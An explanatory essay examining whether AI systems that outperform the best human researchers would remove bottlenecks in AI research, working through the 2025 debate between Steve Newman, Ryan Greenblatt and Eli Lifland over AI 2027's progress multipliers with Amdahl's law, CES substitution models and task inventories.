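# Would AI researchers better than the best humans remove the bottlenecks in AI research?

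## The argument and where it came from

AI research is the work of making AI systems more capable. Researchers think of ways to train a model better, engineers turn those ideas into code, and computers run experiments to test them. The experiments matter because nobody can reliably tell in advance which ideas will work. Steve Newman explains in *When Decades Become Days*, an article on his blog Second Thoughts, that researchers have plenty of ideas, and that the way to test one is to train a new model with the change and see whether it performs better.

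AI systems already do some AI research. If they come to do most or all of it, AI will speed up its own development, and forecasters disagree enormously about how fast AI would then progress. Much of the disagreement is about bottlenecks, which are tasks or inputs slow enough to limit the pace of the whole process, however fast the rest becomes. The question is whether bottlenecks would still hold AI research back once AI outperformed the best human researchers.

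In a small five-week project, an engineer might spend three weeks writing code for a new training method, the experiment might run for one week, and a senior researcher might spend the last week working out what the results mean and what to try next. If an AI does the coding in minutes, the project still takes about two weeks, and an even faster coding AI would barely shorten it. The researcher's week has become a residual task, meaning a research task that AI still does no faster or no better than people when it has taken over most of the others. If a later AI does the interpreting in minutes too, human work no longer delays the project, but the experiment still takes a week to run.

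### How to measure a speedup

AI improves partly because companies use more computing power and partly because of software progress, meaning better algorithms, data and training methods that produce more capable AI from the same computing power. *Takeoff Forecast* (Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, 2025) focuses on software because a better algorithm can be used in the next training run almost at once, while a better chip takes a long time to manufacture in quantity.

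They measure AI's contribution with a progress multiplier, which is how many times faster software progress runs with AI help than without it. If a company would need five weeks without AI to make the software progress it makes in one week with AI, the multiplier is 5. Computing power is roughly the same in both cases.

A multiplier of 25 means 25 times the pace that unaided people would manage at that later date, when many of the easy ideas may be gone, not 25 times the pace of 2025. It also doesn't measure how fast AI does any single task. If all AI research looked like the five-week project, an AI that wrote code thousands of times faster than the engineer would give a multiplier of only 2.5.

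### The exchange of April 2025

Kokotajlo and Lifland wrote their forecast to accompany *AI 2027*, a scenario they published with several co-authors in April 2025, in which superintelligent AI transforms the world within a few years. For each of the forecast's four milestones, they estimated a progress multiplier and how long people working without AI, on a fixed supply of computing power, would need to reach the next one.

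| Milestone | Progress multiplier | Human-only time to the next milestone (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder: does the coding work of AI research as well as the best engineer, much faster and in many copies | 5 | 4 years, with a 15% chance of no gap at all |
| Superhuman AI researcher: does the whole job of the best human AI researcher, much faster and in many copies | 25 | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher: vastly better at AI research than the best person | 250 | 95 years |
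| Artificial superintelligence: vastly better than the best person at every cognitive task | 2,000 | |

The human-only estimates add up to more than a century of work. Applying the multipliers shrinks the median time from superhuman coder to superintelligence to about one year. Kokotajlo and Lifland are open about how much of this is intuition, and their 80% range for the last human-only gap runs from 2.4 years to a million years.

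Newman objected in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that AI research involves far more than designing, running and analysing experiments. Staff also collect and clean data, design evaluations, manage training runs, try out new models informally and test them for safety. Newman expected the list to grow as models spread into fields that need their own experts. He argued that some of these activities would surely be harder to automate than others. The share of the work that nobody had sped up would then limit the overall speedup, a rule known as Amdahl's law. He noted that engineers often run into that limit when they try to double a system's speed, so a speedup of 2,000 times would require automating even the minor tasks.

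Kokotajlo and Lifland had anticipated a version of this. They gave the example of an AI that is no help in carrying out experiments, which take up half of researchers' time, but is brilliant at choosing them. Progress could still more than double, because researchers would learn more from each experiment. Newman accepted that one strength can make up for one weakness, but he denied that this works across dozens of different activities. He added that choosing experiments well is an advanced skill, which AI would probably acquire late.

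### Greenblatt's reply

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, answered in the comments under Newman's post. He thought Newman had overlooked what the milestone means. A superhuman AI researcher is better than the best people by definition, so the variety of the tasks stops mattering: "whatever the humans could have done, the AIs can do better". Laid out in steps, the argument goes like this:

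1. A superhuman AI researcher does the whole job of the best human AI researchers, at least as well as they do and much faster.
2. That job includes every task that people would otherwise have to do to make software progress.
3. So there is no research task left for which the work must wait for a person. (From 1 and 2.)
4. The variety of research tasks can hold the whole to a human pace only if some task still has to wait for a person.

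The conclusion is that once a superhuman AI researcher exists, the variety of research tasks cannot limit progress to a human pace. Anything that still does must be something other than a task, such as a shortage of computing power.

The steps follow from one another, and premise 1 is true by definition. Premise 2 is where people can reasonably disagree, because "AI researcher" sounds like a job title, and many of the activities on Newman's list belong to people with other titles. (He later conceded that he had read the milestone too narrowly.)

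The conclusion is also weaker than it may look. If AI did every task 30 times faster than people but no better, and nothing else slowed research down, research would go 30 times faster. A speedup of 250 or 2,000 times requires the further claim that AI will be even faster, or much better at research than any person. Greenblatt himself thought the multipliers in *AI 2027* were too high.

Newman tested the argument with a hypothetical case in which AI research consists of 200 activities and AI gives little or no help with ten of them, which together make up 1% of the work. Progress could then be at most 100 times faster. Greenblatt replied that superhuman AI researchers would be about 30 times faster than people even at activities where they were no more skilled, which would raise the limit to 3,000 times. Newman answered that speed doesn't help where AIs lack the necessary skill. A huge number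 of very fast AIs that choose experiments badly might be of little use, and people would still have to choose the experiments.

Greenblatt agreed that this could happen, but said that it could not happen after the milestone, because an AI that chooses experiments badly isn't a superhuman AI researcher. He suggested that Newman mainly disagreed about how soon a superhuman AI researcher would arrive, or how much the coders before it would achieve. Newman accepted this as a fair description. The definition doesn't make the hard tasks any easier, but it means that somebody has to automate them before the milestone instead of after it.

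Greenblatt granted that the worry about varied tasks applies to superhuman coders, since people would still choose the experiments and interpret the results. But he doubted that this changes the overall conclusion much, and noted that Newman was mostly criticizing the larger multipliers for later stages. His doubt is reasonable about the size of the eventual speedup, but less so about when it would arrive. If people alone would need four years to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher, a steady multiplier of 5 would cut that to about ten months, but a multiplier of 2 would cut it only to two years.

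He also qualified his argument by saying that computing power is a separate matter and could be very important. He wrote that anyone who expects a shortage of computing power to hold research back has to argue for that directly and show that better researchers could not get around the shortage by learning more from each experiment.

### A thousand mathematicians

Greenblatt proposed a thought experiment to separate the two issues. In it, software copies of the 1,000 best mathematicians in the world, a billion of each, run at 1,000 times human speed, so a year of thinking takes less than nine hours. Greenblatt assumed, for simplicity, that pure mathematics gains nothing from computing power, and expected mathematics to advance more than 1,000 times faster.

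He chose mathematics because of that assumption. Mathematical research also consists of many different tasks, but the best mathematicians can already do them or could learn to. If variety were enough to rule out a huge speedup, it should rule one out in mathematics too, and it doesn't seem to. So anyone who expects the speedup in mathematics but not in AI research needs to point to another difference between the fields. The obvious one is that AI researchers need computers for their experiments.

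This is a good reply to the point about variety. But it gives no reason to expect that AI will reach the level of the best researchers, because it starts with copies of the best mathematicians. Mathematics is also unusually self-contained. A mathematician who needs a colleague's help can ask another copy that runs just as fast, whereas an AI company also relies on technicians who replace failed chips by hand.

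A later version of the argument considers computing power again. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland compare imaginary companies that have the same total computing power but different amounts of labour and time. They argue that anyone who thinks a company with fewer researchers and less working time would make much less progress should also expect a company with a very large number of automated researchers to make much more.

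### A faster pace or an accelerating one

Even a very large multiplier on research speed doesn't determine whether progress will keep accelerating, with each doubling of software efficiency taking less time than the last. Suppose AI makes research ten times faster, so that the next doubling takes five weeks instead of fifty. Better software then improves the AI researchers, which shortens the doubling after that, but the remaining ideas are harder to find, which lengthens it. The doublings might take five weeks, then four, then three if the first effect is stronger, or five, then six, then seven if the second is.

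Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call this self-sustaining acceleration and give a condition for it. Write $A$ for the efficiency of the algorithms, $\dot{A}$ for the rate at which it improves, and $C$ for the capabilities of AI. An elasticity $\varepsilon_{Y,X}$ is the percentage change in $Y$ that follows from a 1% change in $X$. With the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power fixed, progress keeps accelerating if

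$$\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A} + \varepsilon_{\dot{A},C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

The term before the plus sign represents how past discoveries make new ones easier or harder. The product after it represents the feedback loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. Growth continues at a constant rate if the total is exactly 1 and gradually slows if the total is below 1.

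Full automation may strengthen the feedback, but it won't necessarily push the total above 1. Cunningham and colleagues therefore reject the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 inference that machines able to design better machines must set off an intelligence explosion. Their rough estimate is that AI has not reached the threshold yet. To reach it, a one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of AI ability, would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Reports from engineers suggest about 9%, though the figure has been rising. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) gives a similar threshold and the same caution that rapid progress can occur without self-amplification.

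People often conflate these ideas under the name "recursive self-improvement". In a 2026 note for METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, two researchers who co-wrote the economics paper explain that they avoided using the name as a technical term because some people use it for any feedback from AI to AI research, and others only for feedback that leads to accelerating or fully autonomous growth.

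Greenblatt's argument about tasks concerns the speedup at a milestone, so it cannot settle whether progress would keep accelerating. He does expect a strong feedback loop. In the August 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ryan Greenblatt*, his median guess was that AI able to match the top human experts in AI research would produce four or five years' worth of AI progress in one year, which is far less than a 250-fold speedup.

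Judging the argument starts with defining exactly what the AI must do better than people. Amdahl's law then shows how much any leftover task would limit the speedup. The law can be used to estimate what superhuman coding would achieve by itself, how long the remaining tasks would still need people, and how fast research would move once none of them did. That last estimate must account for the shortage of computing power, which Greenblatt set aside, and then for any limits that neither skill nor more chips would remove.

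## Define what the AI must do better than people

Greenblatt's argument works if "the job of the best human AI researcher" includes everything people do to produce a better model. If it includes only what research scientists do, the people who gather data or write evaluations could still slow down the rest of the work.

### The milestones in full

Kokotajlo and Lifland's definition of a superhuman coder includes several conditions that their one-line summary leaves out. An AI company must be able to run 30 times as many agents as it has human researchers, using 5% of its computing power. On average, each agent must complete the coding tasks in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best coder. Speed here means how quickly tasks are finished, so an agent that wrote code 1,000 times as fast as a person but spent nearly all its time fixing its own mistakes could still fail. The agents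 must also be 30 times as fast as other top coders at tasks in those coders' specialities. Coding includes implementing an experiment, but not thinking of it or deciding whether to run it.

A superhuman AI researcher must meet the same conditions across the whole job of the best human AI researcher. A company with 1,000 researchers would then have 30,000 agents, each working 30 times as fast as its best researcher, which amounts to at least 900 times the labour of its staff. The limit of 5% of the company's chips matters because an AI that needed all of them would leave none for experiments.

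The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a later forecast from the group behind *AI 2027*, changed both definitions. The main coding milestone is now the automated coder, an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff. An AI passes this test if a present-day company whose coders use no AI could remove all of them, run the AI using 5% of its computing power, and make progress as fast as before.

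The new superhuman AI researcher must pass that test and also match people in research taste, the skill of choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results. Using 1% of the company's computing power, it must show as much taste as a human research staff would if every member were as skilled as the best one.

The December definition no longer requires either AI to be 30 times as fast or 30 times as numerous. This affects Greenblatt's argument, because its first premise is that the AI works much faster than people. The April 2025 definition guaranteed that premise, but anyone using the December one has to argue for it.

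In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview, Lifland said that by the time an AI can replace every coder, it will probably be much better than people at most tasks. That seems right, because an AI that was excellent at most coding but very bad at debugging large training runs couldn't replace every coder, and its other skills would probably keep improving while developers worked on its debugging. But Lifland also said that people would still be useful for coding at that point, even though the company could manage without them.

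### Three ways to read "better"

"Better than the best AI researchers" could mean better at what people with that job title do, such as proposing new methods and interpreting experiments. Newman first understood the milestone this way. An AI could meet that standard while the company still waited weeks for doctors to check its medical training data.

"Better than the best humans" could also mean better on average over all research work, but an AI with a high average speedup can still be slow at one task. Suppose a project consists of ten tasks that each take a person ten days. An AI does nine of them 33 times as fast as a person and the tenth no faster. Its average speedup is about 30, but it finishes the project only about 8 times as fast, in almost 13 days instead of 100, because the tenth task still takes ten days.

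Greenblatt's argument depends on a broader definition, in which the AI is better than people at every activity that goes into making a better model, no matter who does it now. Otherwise, a single activity that people still do faster might hold up the others.

Lifland thought "every" was slightly too strict. Greenblatt wrote under Newman's post that a superhuman AI researcher must beat people at whatever task would otherwise be the bottleneck. Lifland replied that it could be worse than people at a few activities, but not much worse, because it still had to do the whole job 30 times as fast.

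The arithmetic supports his claim. If a job takes a person 100 days, the AI has 3.3 days for all of it. It could spend two days on a task that takes a person one, but only if it finished the other 99 days of work in 1.3 days. "On average" in the definition must therefore refer to the time the whole job takes, because an AI that spends ten days on one task could still meet a definition based on the average of the speedups on separate tasks.

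Greenblatt answered that he could accept weak spots, provided that they didn't hold up the rest and that adding human researchers would contribute almost nothing. That last condition is a good definition of full automation of AI research. Lifland agreed that the two of them differed only in wording. The conditions aren't strictly identical. In the 100-day example, people would still be useful, because a person who took over the AI's weak task would cut the project from 3.3 days to 2.3. But Greenblatt concluded only that the variety of tasks could not keep research at a human pace, and an AI that does the whole job 30 times as fast meets that standard whether or not people could still help.

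Greenblatt took the broad reading, writing that such an AI would have to be better than people at "basically everything except vision". He softened this in a footnote, saying the AI would probably have to compete with the best human experts at basically everything else and beat them at the more central parts of AI research. He expected it to arrive at about the same time as an AI that could do any remote job that doesn't require sight, apart from some niche expertise.

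Newman asked why vision was exempt, and whether the AI would have to be a superb creative writer before it could improve the creative writing of later models. Greenblatt pointed out that human researchers improve models' writing without being great writers themselves. He thought the AI would mainly need to learn from limited experience about as well as people do, because it could then pick up other skills as a project required them. He also thought it could quickly learn on the job nearly all the expertise that matters from outside machine learning and software, except perhaps how to get data from people.

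That is a claim about how AI companies work, so it doesn't follow from the definition. Greenblatt offered it as his own view, and Newman, who has never worked at an AI company, had little evidence against it.

### What Newman gave up

In a follow-up post, Newman accepted the broad reading and said he no longer expected Amdahl's law to limit progress after each milestone. He added that he might now expect the milestones to take longer to reach.

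He still doubted the larger multipliers, but acknowledged that his intuition might be wrong. He also thought "superhuman AI researcher" was a very bad name for an AI with such a wide range of skills, because it makes the broad definition easy to forget. His own first post, which lost track of that definition, is good evidence that he was right about the name.

### Is the argument true by definition?

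One could object that the exchange is circular. If a superhuman AI researcher is defined as an AI that leaves no research task waiting for people, then it is true by definition that no task waits for people once it exists. The objection is correct as far as it goes. No experiment could refute that inference, and it gives no reason to think that anyone will ever build such an AI.

Defining what the AI must do better than people stops forecasters from counting the same difficulty twice. Suppose a forecaster thinks that preparing medical data will take five years longer to automate than anything else. She can include data work in the milestone and put its date five years later. Or she can leave data work out, keep the earlier date and expect a smaller speedup when the milestone arrives. If she delays the milestone and also reduces the speedup because of data work, she has counted the same problem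 twice. Newman's original objection came close to this, since he applied the limit from hard tasks to milestones that an AI could reach only by mastering those tasks.

The size of the speedup doesn't follow from the definition either. Under the April 2025 definition, a company would have at least 900 times the labour of its staff, yet Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate a progress multiplier of only 25. They based that estimate mostly on surveys of AI researchers, and people can dispute it while accepting the definition.

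*A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*, a forum post, instead grades AIs by how much they accelerate research labour. A "3x AI" triples it. This makes the acceleration true by definition and leaves open which tasks the AI can do. The post has a separate category for the point when human thinking is obsolete, which covers AIs that strictly dominate top experts at virtually every cognitive task a person could do remotely. Such an AI needs to be only twice as fast as the experts, at no more than five times the cost, so an AI could make human thinking obsolete without being 30 times as fast as people.

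The charge of circularity is stronger against anyone who uses the broad definition to rule out bottlenecks and a narrower one to predict when the AI will arrive. Kokotajlo and Lifland may have done this to some extent. To teach a superhuman coder what it might still need to learn, they suggest training it to manage a research team, replicate a paper, improve on the best existing result and predict how an experiment will turn out, which are all skills of a research scientist. Training an AI to find and manage hundreds of medical specialists who write test questions would be a rather different project.

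Lifland replied to Newman that the distinction matters less than it seems. He considers research taste the key skill and thinks it transfers fairly well between fields. He also expects an AI that can handle long, varied projects to apply much of that ability to other work and to pick up specialist knowledge quickly. He agreed that the forecast had not thoroughly justified these assumptions.

### Which activities count

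Checking the broad reading requires a list of what goes into a better model, and in the spring of 2025 Newman knew of no complete one. Owen had interviewed researchers about their work for *Automation of AI R&D* (2024), and they considered engineering easier to automate than coming up with ideas. Newman thought Owen's breakdown of the work concentrated too much on experiments. A commenter called roottwo then proposed six kinds of activity. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) later gave a definition built on Owen's, with stages for choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results.

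| Activity | Who counts it as AI research |
|---|---|
| Algorithms: choosing questions, running experiments and interpreting them | Everyone |
| Engineering: building and maintaining the software and systems for training | Everyone |
| Data: collecting and cleaning it, and hiring people to produce or check it | Newman includes it; Chan and colleagues include generating and collecting datasets; Lifland would treat data collection separately |
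| Safety research and evaluation | Chan and colleagues include it; roottwo sets it aside when asking how fast a company could improve its internal models |
| Product: design, legal compliance and marketing | roottwo sets it aside for the same reason |
| Physical infrastructure: chips, buildings and power | roottwo keeps it but is unsure how much it matters; Greenblatt makes an exception for physical tasks |

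Leaving out product work is reasonable, because a company can improve its internal models without selling them. It could also postpone some safety research and still build a more capable model. But its researchers would still need tests of ability to tell whether a change has worked. Physical work may be a different kind of limit.

The disagreement about data is more serious. Lifland was inclined to count only what researchers and engineers at AI companies already do, which he thought would mainly exclude data collection. The progress multiplier in the 2025 forecast also leaves out the use of new models to generate training data, though he wasn't sure that was the right choice. The AI Futures Project later assumed that data improves in proportion to algorithms. Lifland then moved his personal forecast later than the model's, partly because data might be a bottleneck that the model misses.

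A forecaster can separate data from research to keep a model simple, but Greenblatt's argument has to cover both, because its second premise includes every task needed for software progress, and better data is part of that progress. If models still need people to write or check their training data, progress has to wait for those people, even if they aren't called researchers. The argument works only if the AI can do this work too, or if AI development eventually stops needing data from people, as Greenblatt expects.

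In June 2026, Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho of the research organisation Epoch AI published a much fuller inventory. They listed over sixty tasks in six categories and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. They called the list their best first attempt and asked readers to report missing tasks. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, the categories run from choosing research directions to communicating findings, and include building code and datasets. The inventory therefore counts at least some data work as AI research, as Newman wanted.

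The list also has gaps. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, note that the list covers decisions such as which experiment to run next and whether to commit a large amount of computing power to a project. It leaves out safety decisions, such as whether to relax the monitoring of AI agents. The tasks can also change as AI takes over more of them. Chan and colleagues suggest that people may spend more time checking that AIs have designed and run experiments correctly, which would be a new task that a list of earlier work might miss.

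AI companies have begun to report automation in similar terms. OpenAI sorted the work of its coding agents by Epoch's six phases and found that their use grew across the stages of research between January and August 2026, though they still rarely did high-level planning. Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% six months earlier. Leading means doing most of a task from a general request while people supervise and approve the result. Claude was not fully autonomous in any part of the work Anthropic measured.

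Pistillo and colleagues warn that a company-wide share can hide a line of research in which AI already leads every task. It can also hide a task that AI doesn't lead at all. If the share reached 95%, the remaining 5% could be spread thinly over all the tasks, or it could be the whole of one task that every project needs. Only a breakdown by task would distinguish these two cases.

In *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on an AI model for mathematics and search, nine of the model's main contributors each rated how much responsibility AI could take for 11 kinds of development work. They saw much more room for AI to work independently on operational tasks than on design. A single average of all 99 ratings would have hidden this difference. These are one team's opinions, but they fit what the researchers told Owen two years earlier.

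### Questions to ask about a "superhuman researcher"

Anyone who hears that an AI has reached this level, or soon will, can ask:

1. Which activities does the claim cover? If it leaves out data or testing, who will do that work, and how fast?
2. Is the AI better at each activity, better on average, or faster at the job as a whole?
3. If the company hired the best people in the world for the AI's weakest activities, would progress speed up noticeably? If so, people can still contribute, and the company hasn't fully automated its research.
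4. Who are the people in the comparison? An AI that matches coders working without AI, as an automated coder must, may still fall short of coders who use it.
5. How fast is the AI, how many copies can the company run, and how much computing power do they leave for experiments?
6. Does the evidence cover the same activities as the claim? As Chan and colleagues point out, current benchmarks mainly test software engineering, so a high score gives little reason to think that an AI can choose which ideas are worth testing.

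## Calculate how much the slow tasks hold back the whole

If we know which research tasks an AI does and how fast it does them, we can use Amdahl's law to estimate how much faster the research as a whole will go. The law adds up the time each task takes. Averaging the speedups gives the wrong answer, as it did for the ten-task project. The law is based on a point that Gene Amdahl, a computer architect, made in 1967, that adding processors to a computer doesn't speed up the parts of a program that have to run one step after another.

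### Amdahl's law

Suppose a job takes 100 days, and a machine does a fraction $s$ of it $k$ times as fast as before. That part now takes $100s/k$ days, and the rest still takes $100(1-s)$ days. Dividing the old total by the new one gives the speedup:

$$S=\frac{1}{(1-s)+s/k}$$

However large $k$ becomes, $S$ stays below $1/(1-s)$. A machine that leaves half the job untouched can never make the whole more than twice as fast. For a job with many tasks, where task $i$ takes a fraction $s_i$ of the time and becomes $k_i$ times as fast, the same reasoning gives

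$$S=\frac{1}{\sum_i s_i/k_i}$$

In a hypothetical AI lab, staff spend 50% of their time on coding, 30% on choosing experiments and interpreting the results, 15% on infrastructure and data, and 5% on everything else. If an AI did the coding 100 times as fast, 100 days of work would take 50.5 days, so the lab would work about twice as fast. An AI that coded only 10 times as fast would already make the lab about 1.8 times as fast.

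Suppose AI does all but the last 5% of a 100-day project at 30 times human speed. The automated work takes 3.2 days and the leftover work still takes five days, so the lab is about 12 times as fast. The leftover work now takes 61% of the time, up from 5%. If AI also does the leftover work at 30 times human speed, the whole project takes 3.3 days and the lab is 30 times as fast.

The speedup from automating the same 5% of the work therefore depends heavily on when AI takes it over. The lab would have sped up by only about 5% if AI had started with that work, but it becomes two and a half times as fast as it was just before if AI takes that work over last. So it matters a lot whether an AI can do every research task or only nearly every one.

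The law assumes that the lab still needs the same amount of each kind of work for a given amount of progress. It also assumes, less obviously, that staff whose old work has disappeared can do something else. A lab of 100 people might have 50 writing code, 30 choosing and interpreting experiments, 15 looking after infrastructure and data, and five doing the rest. To make progress twice as fast once AI writes the code, it needs about 60 people choosing and interpreting experiments, 30 on infrastructure and data, and ten on the rest. So 30 of the 50 programmers have to become good research scientists. If nobody can change jobs, and the lab needs every kind of work in fixed proportions, superhuman coding produces much more code but no extra progress.

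### The dispute over 200 activities

Newman's example of 200 activities came from an exchange in the comments on *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*. A commenter asked whether the law might work in AI's favour. If people are slow at research because they are especially bad at some part of it, an AI good at that part might need far less than the century of work people would need.

Newman replied that the law isn't symmetric. Even if AI were vastly better than people at 150 of the activities, including those that people are worst at, and moderately better at another 40, the last ten would still limit the speedup to $1/0.01 = 100$ if they made up only 1% of the work. His 1% was generous, because ten average activities on a list of 200 would make up 5% of the work and limit the speedup to $1/0.05 = 20$.

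The commenter then proposed a case in which 199 activities each take people one year and the last takes 100 years. An AI that is half as good as people at some of the 199, but 100 times as good at the slow one, would finish in two years. That is correct if the activities can run in parallel, because the slowest one then determines the total time. But the case depends on a single activity taking far longer than the others, and when Newman asked which activity in AI research does, he didn't get an example.

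Even if Newman's ten activities are realistic, they matter much more for large multipliers than for small ones. To make the lab 25 times as fast, which is the multiplier in *AI 2027* for a superhuman AI researcher, AI would have to do the other 190 activities 33 times as fast instead of 25, a modest extra demand. But the lab could not become 250 or 2,000 times as fast, however quickly AI did the other 190.

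Greenblatt's limit of 3,000 comes from the same formula. If AIs do the ten hard activities 30 times as fast as people, the 1% of the work shrinks to a thirtieth of 1%, even if those activities gain nothing from extra workers. Greenblatt added that in *AI 2027*, the AIs run at 100 times human speed by the time progress is 1,000 times faster, which would put the limit at 10,000.

The figure of 3,000 is a ceiling that the lab reaches only if the other 190 activities take no time. If AI also does those 30 times as fast as people, the whole lab is only 30 times as fast. For a speedup of 2,000, AI would have to do them about 6,000 times as fast as people. Greenblatt's reply removes the obstacle Newman described, but it is not evidence that anyone will get near the ceiling.

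Newman's reply that speed doesn't help where AIs lack the skill was also about tasks other than choosing experiments. If AIs can't tell a good business plan from a bad one, it may be hard to train an AI to run a business without human judges. When he said that AI gave no help with a task, he had already allowed for AIs' speed and numbers.

He also conceded that a company can make up for some lack of quality with speed and numbers. It can have many AIs answer the same question and take the most common answer, or have them produce many attempts and keep the best. The second method works only if the company can reliably recognise the best attempt. Suppose one in four of a good researcher's ideas works, but only one in 20 of an AI's. If a quick check can sort the ideas, an AI that thinks 30 times as fast can easily keep up. If the only check is to run the experiment, the company has to run five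 times as many experiments for each success, and faster thinking doesn't help. Choosing which experiments to run is close to this second case.

Greenblatt pointed out that AIs don't need to be better than humans to speed up the work. If people could do something in ten years with no delays outside their control, equally good AIs running ten times as fast could do it in one year. Newman explained that he had meant AIs below the human level, at some stage before the milestone, so little disagreement remained.

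### When more of one task makes up for less of another

Amdahl's law assumes that the amount of each task is fixed, but real labs can change how much of each they do. The invented lab spends half its time on coding because that was worthwhile when coding was slow. Once coding takes almost no time, its scientists might test five versions of an idea instead of thinking hard about which one is best, or have the AI write extra checks that make the results easier to interpret.

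Economists represent this freedom with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution formula, or CES. Let $x_i$ be how much of task $i$ the lab gets done each month, as a multiple of what it did before, and let $Y$ be the pace of progress, again as a multiple. Then

$$Y=\Big(\sum_i s_i\,x_i^{\rho}\Big)^{1/\rho}$$

where the $s_i$ are the original shares of staff time and $\rho$ measures how well tasks stand in for each other. The elasticity of substitution is $1/(1-\rho)$. As $\rho$ falls towards minus infinity, the elasticity falls to zero, the lab needs the tasks in fixed proportions, and the scarcest one sets the pace. At $\rho = 0$ the elasticity is 1 and the formula becomes $Y=\prod_i x_i^{s_i}$, which economists call Cobb–Douglas. At $\rho = 1$ the tasks are perfect substitutes, and a lab with enough code could do without choosing experiments.

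If everyone stays in the same job, a coding speedup of 100 makes $x$ equal to 100 for coding and leaves it at 1 for everything else. With $\rho=-0.2$, for example, the result is

$$Y=(0.5\times100^{-0.2}+0.5)^{-5}\approx 6$$

If the lab can instead move its staff to wherever they add most, and task $i$ has become $k_i$ times as fast, the best pace it can reach is

$$Y=\Big(\sum_i s_i\,k_i^{\,\rho/(1-\rho)}\Big)^{(1-\rho)/\rho}$$

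In fixed proportions the exponent on $k_i$ becomes $-1$ and this turns into Amdahl's law.

| How well tasks substitute | Coding 100x, nobody reassigned | Coding 100x, staff reassigned freely | All but the last 5% at 30x, staff reassigned freely | Every task at 30x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed proportions | 1 | 2.0 (Amdahl's law) | 12 | 30 |
| $\rho=-1$ (elasticity 0.5) | 2.0 | 3.3 | 20 | 30 |
| $\rho=-0.2$ (elasticity 0.83) | 6.0 | 6.5 | 24 | 30 |
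| Cobb–Douglas (elasticity 1) | 10 | 10 | 25 | 30 |

So two people can agree that AI has made coding 100 times as fast and still disagree by a factor of ten about how much this speeds up the lab. Part of the gap comes from how well they think one task can substitute for another, and part from how easily they think staff can move between tasks. In *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of AI's effect on the whole economy, a planner can move all human labour to the tasks that AI can't yet do, which weakens the bottlenecks. If workers are slow to move, the same bottlenecks hold growth back more. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (2025) uses the CES formula for a worker with two equally important tasks and a fixed amount of time for each, as in the first column of the table. It notes in a footnote that output may change if the worker can shift time between tasks.

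Newman's limit of 100 also depends on the substitution parameter. He assumed fixed proportions and that the entire workforce had moved to the ten remaining activities. If people can move and $\rho$ is $-1$, the same 1% of unaided work limits the speedup to 10,000. If nobody can move and the proportions are fixed, there is no speedup. But the results differ much less at speeds closer to those in the definition of a superhuman AI researcher. If AI does the other 99% of the work 30 times as fast and staff can move, the lab goes 23 times as fast with fixed proportions and 29 times as fast under Cobb–Douglas.

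The last column of the table is Greenblatt's argument in formal terms. If every $x_i$ is 30, then

$$Y=\Big(\sum_i s_i\,30^{\rho}\Big)^{1/\rho}=30\,\Big(\sum_i s_i\Big)^{1/\rho}=30$$

because the shares add up to 1. The value of $\rho$ has dropped out. This isn't a peculiarity of the formula. $Y$ is a kind of average of the speedups, and no average of numbers that are all at least 30 can be less than 30. People who disagree completely about how well research tasks substitute for each other should still agree about this case.

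The calculation assumes that the sum includes everything research needs. If computing power for experiments is one of the inputs and doesn't increase, its $x_i$ is still 1 and the answer depends on $\rho$ again. The result is also more reliable for an increase in speed than for an increase in the number of researchers. A lab in which everything happens 30 times as fast does the same things in a thirtieth of the time, but in a lab with 30 times as many researchers, many of them may try the same idea.

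### Can better experiments make up for slow work?

Kokotajlo and Lifland thought it was a conceptual mistake to apply Amdahl's law to single tasks, as they had heard people do. By that reasoning, if researchers spend 10% of their time on something that AI can't speed up, such as gathering data from people, progress can't go more than ten times as fast. They argued that the speed of today's tasks doesn't limit the speed of the whole process, because a lab that chooses experiments $N$ times as valuable makes progress $N$ times as fast whatever happens to the rest of the work. They also expected synthetic data to relieve the shortage of data from people.

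In their example, an AI helps only with choosing experiments, which leaves half the work. If choosing takes no time, the lab can run twice as many experiments. If the lab also learns three times as much from each experiment, progress is six times as fast. Amdahl's law gives a limit of two because it assumes that the amount of work stays the same, but an AI that chooses better experiments reduces the amount of work.

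Newman objected that progress isn't simply how fast a lab runs experiments multiplied by how well it chooses them. For example, when good answers are a matter of judgment, it can be hard to tell whether a model's answers are any good. He couldn't see how a company could quickly improve a model at such tasks, however fast it progressed elsewhere. Even well-chosen experiments are of limited use if the lab can't measure their results.

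The invented lab shows how both of them can be partly right. Suppose that better choices let it make the same progress with a tenth of the experiments, but that the 20 days of infrastructure, data and other work don't depend on the number of experiments. The coding, choosing and interpreting then take eight days instead of 80, so the total falls from 100 days to 28. That makes the lab about 3.6 times as fast, not ten, and even perfect choices couldn't make it more than five times as fast. Better choices can get a lab past the limit from slow coding, but Amdahl's law still applies to any work that doesn't shrink along with the experiments.

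Kokotajlo and Lifland would presumably say that very little work is like that. In his follow-up, *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Newman quoted a respondent who described research taste as a multiplier that isn't tied to many separate activities, and who asked him for examples of activities in which AI's abilities wouldn't improve together. Newman had offered some candidates, including building new tests and simulated environments for training, and preparing data in specialist fields such as health care. But neither he nor anyone else in the discussion had figures for how much of the work these activities make up.

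Newman was right, though, that minor tasks matter at the largest speedups. At a speedup of 2,000, a task that used to take one day in every 2,000 would take all the available time unless someone sped it up or found a way to do less of it.

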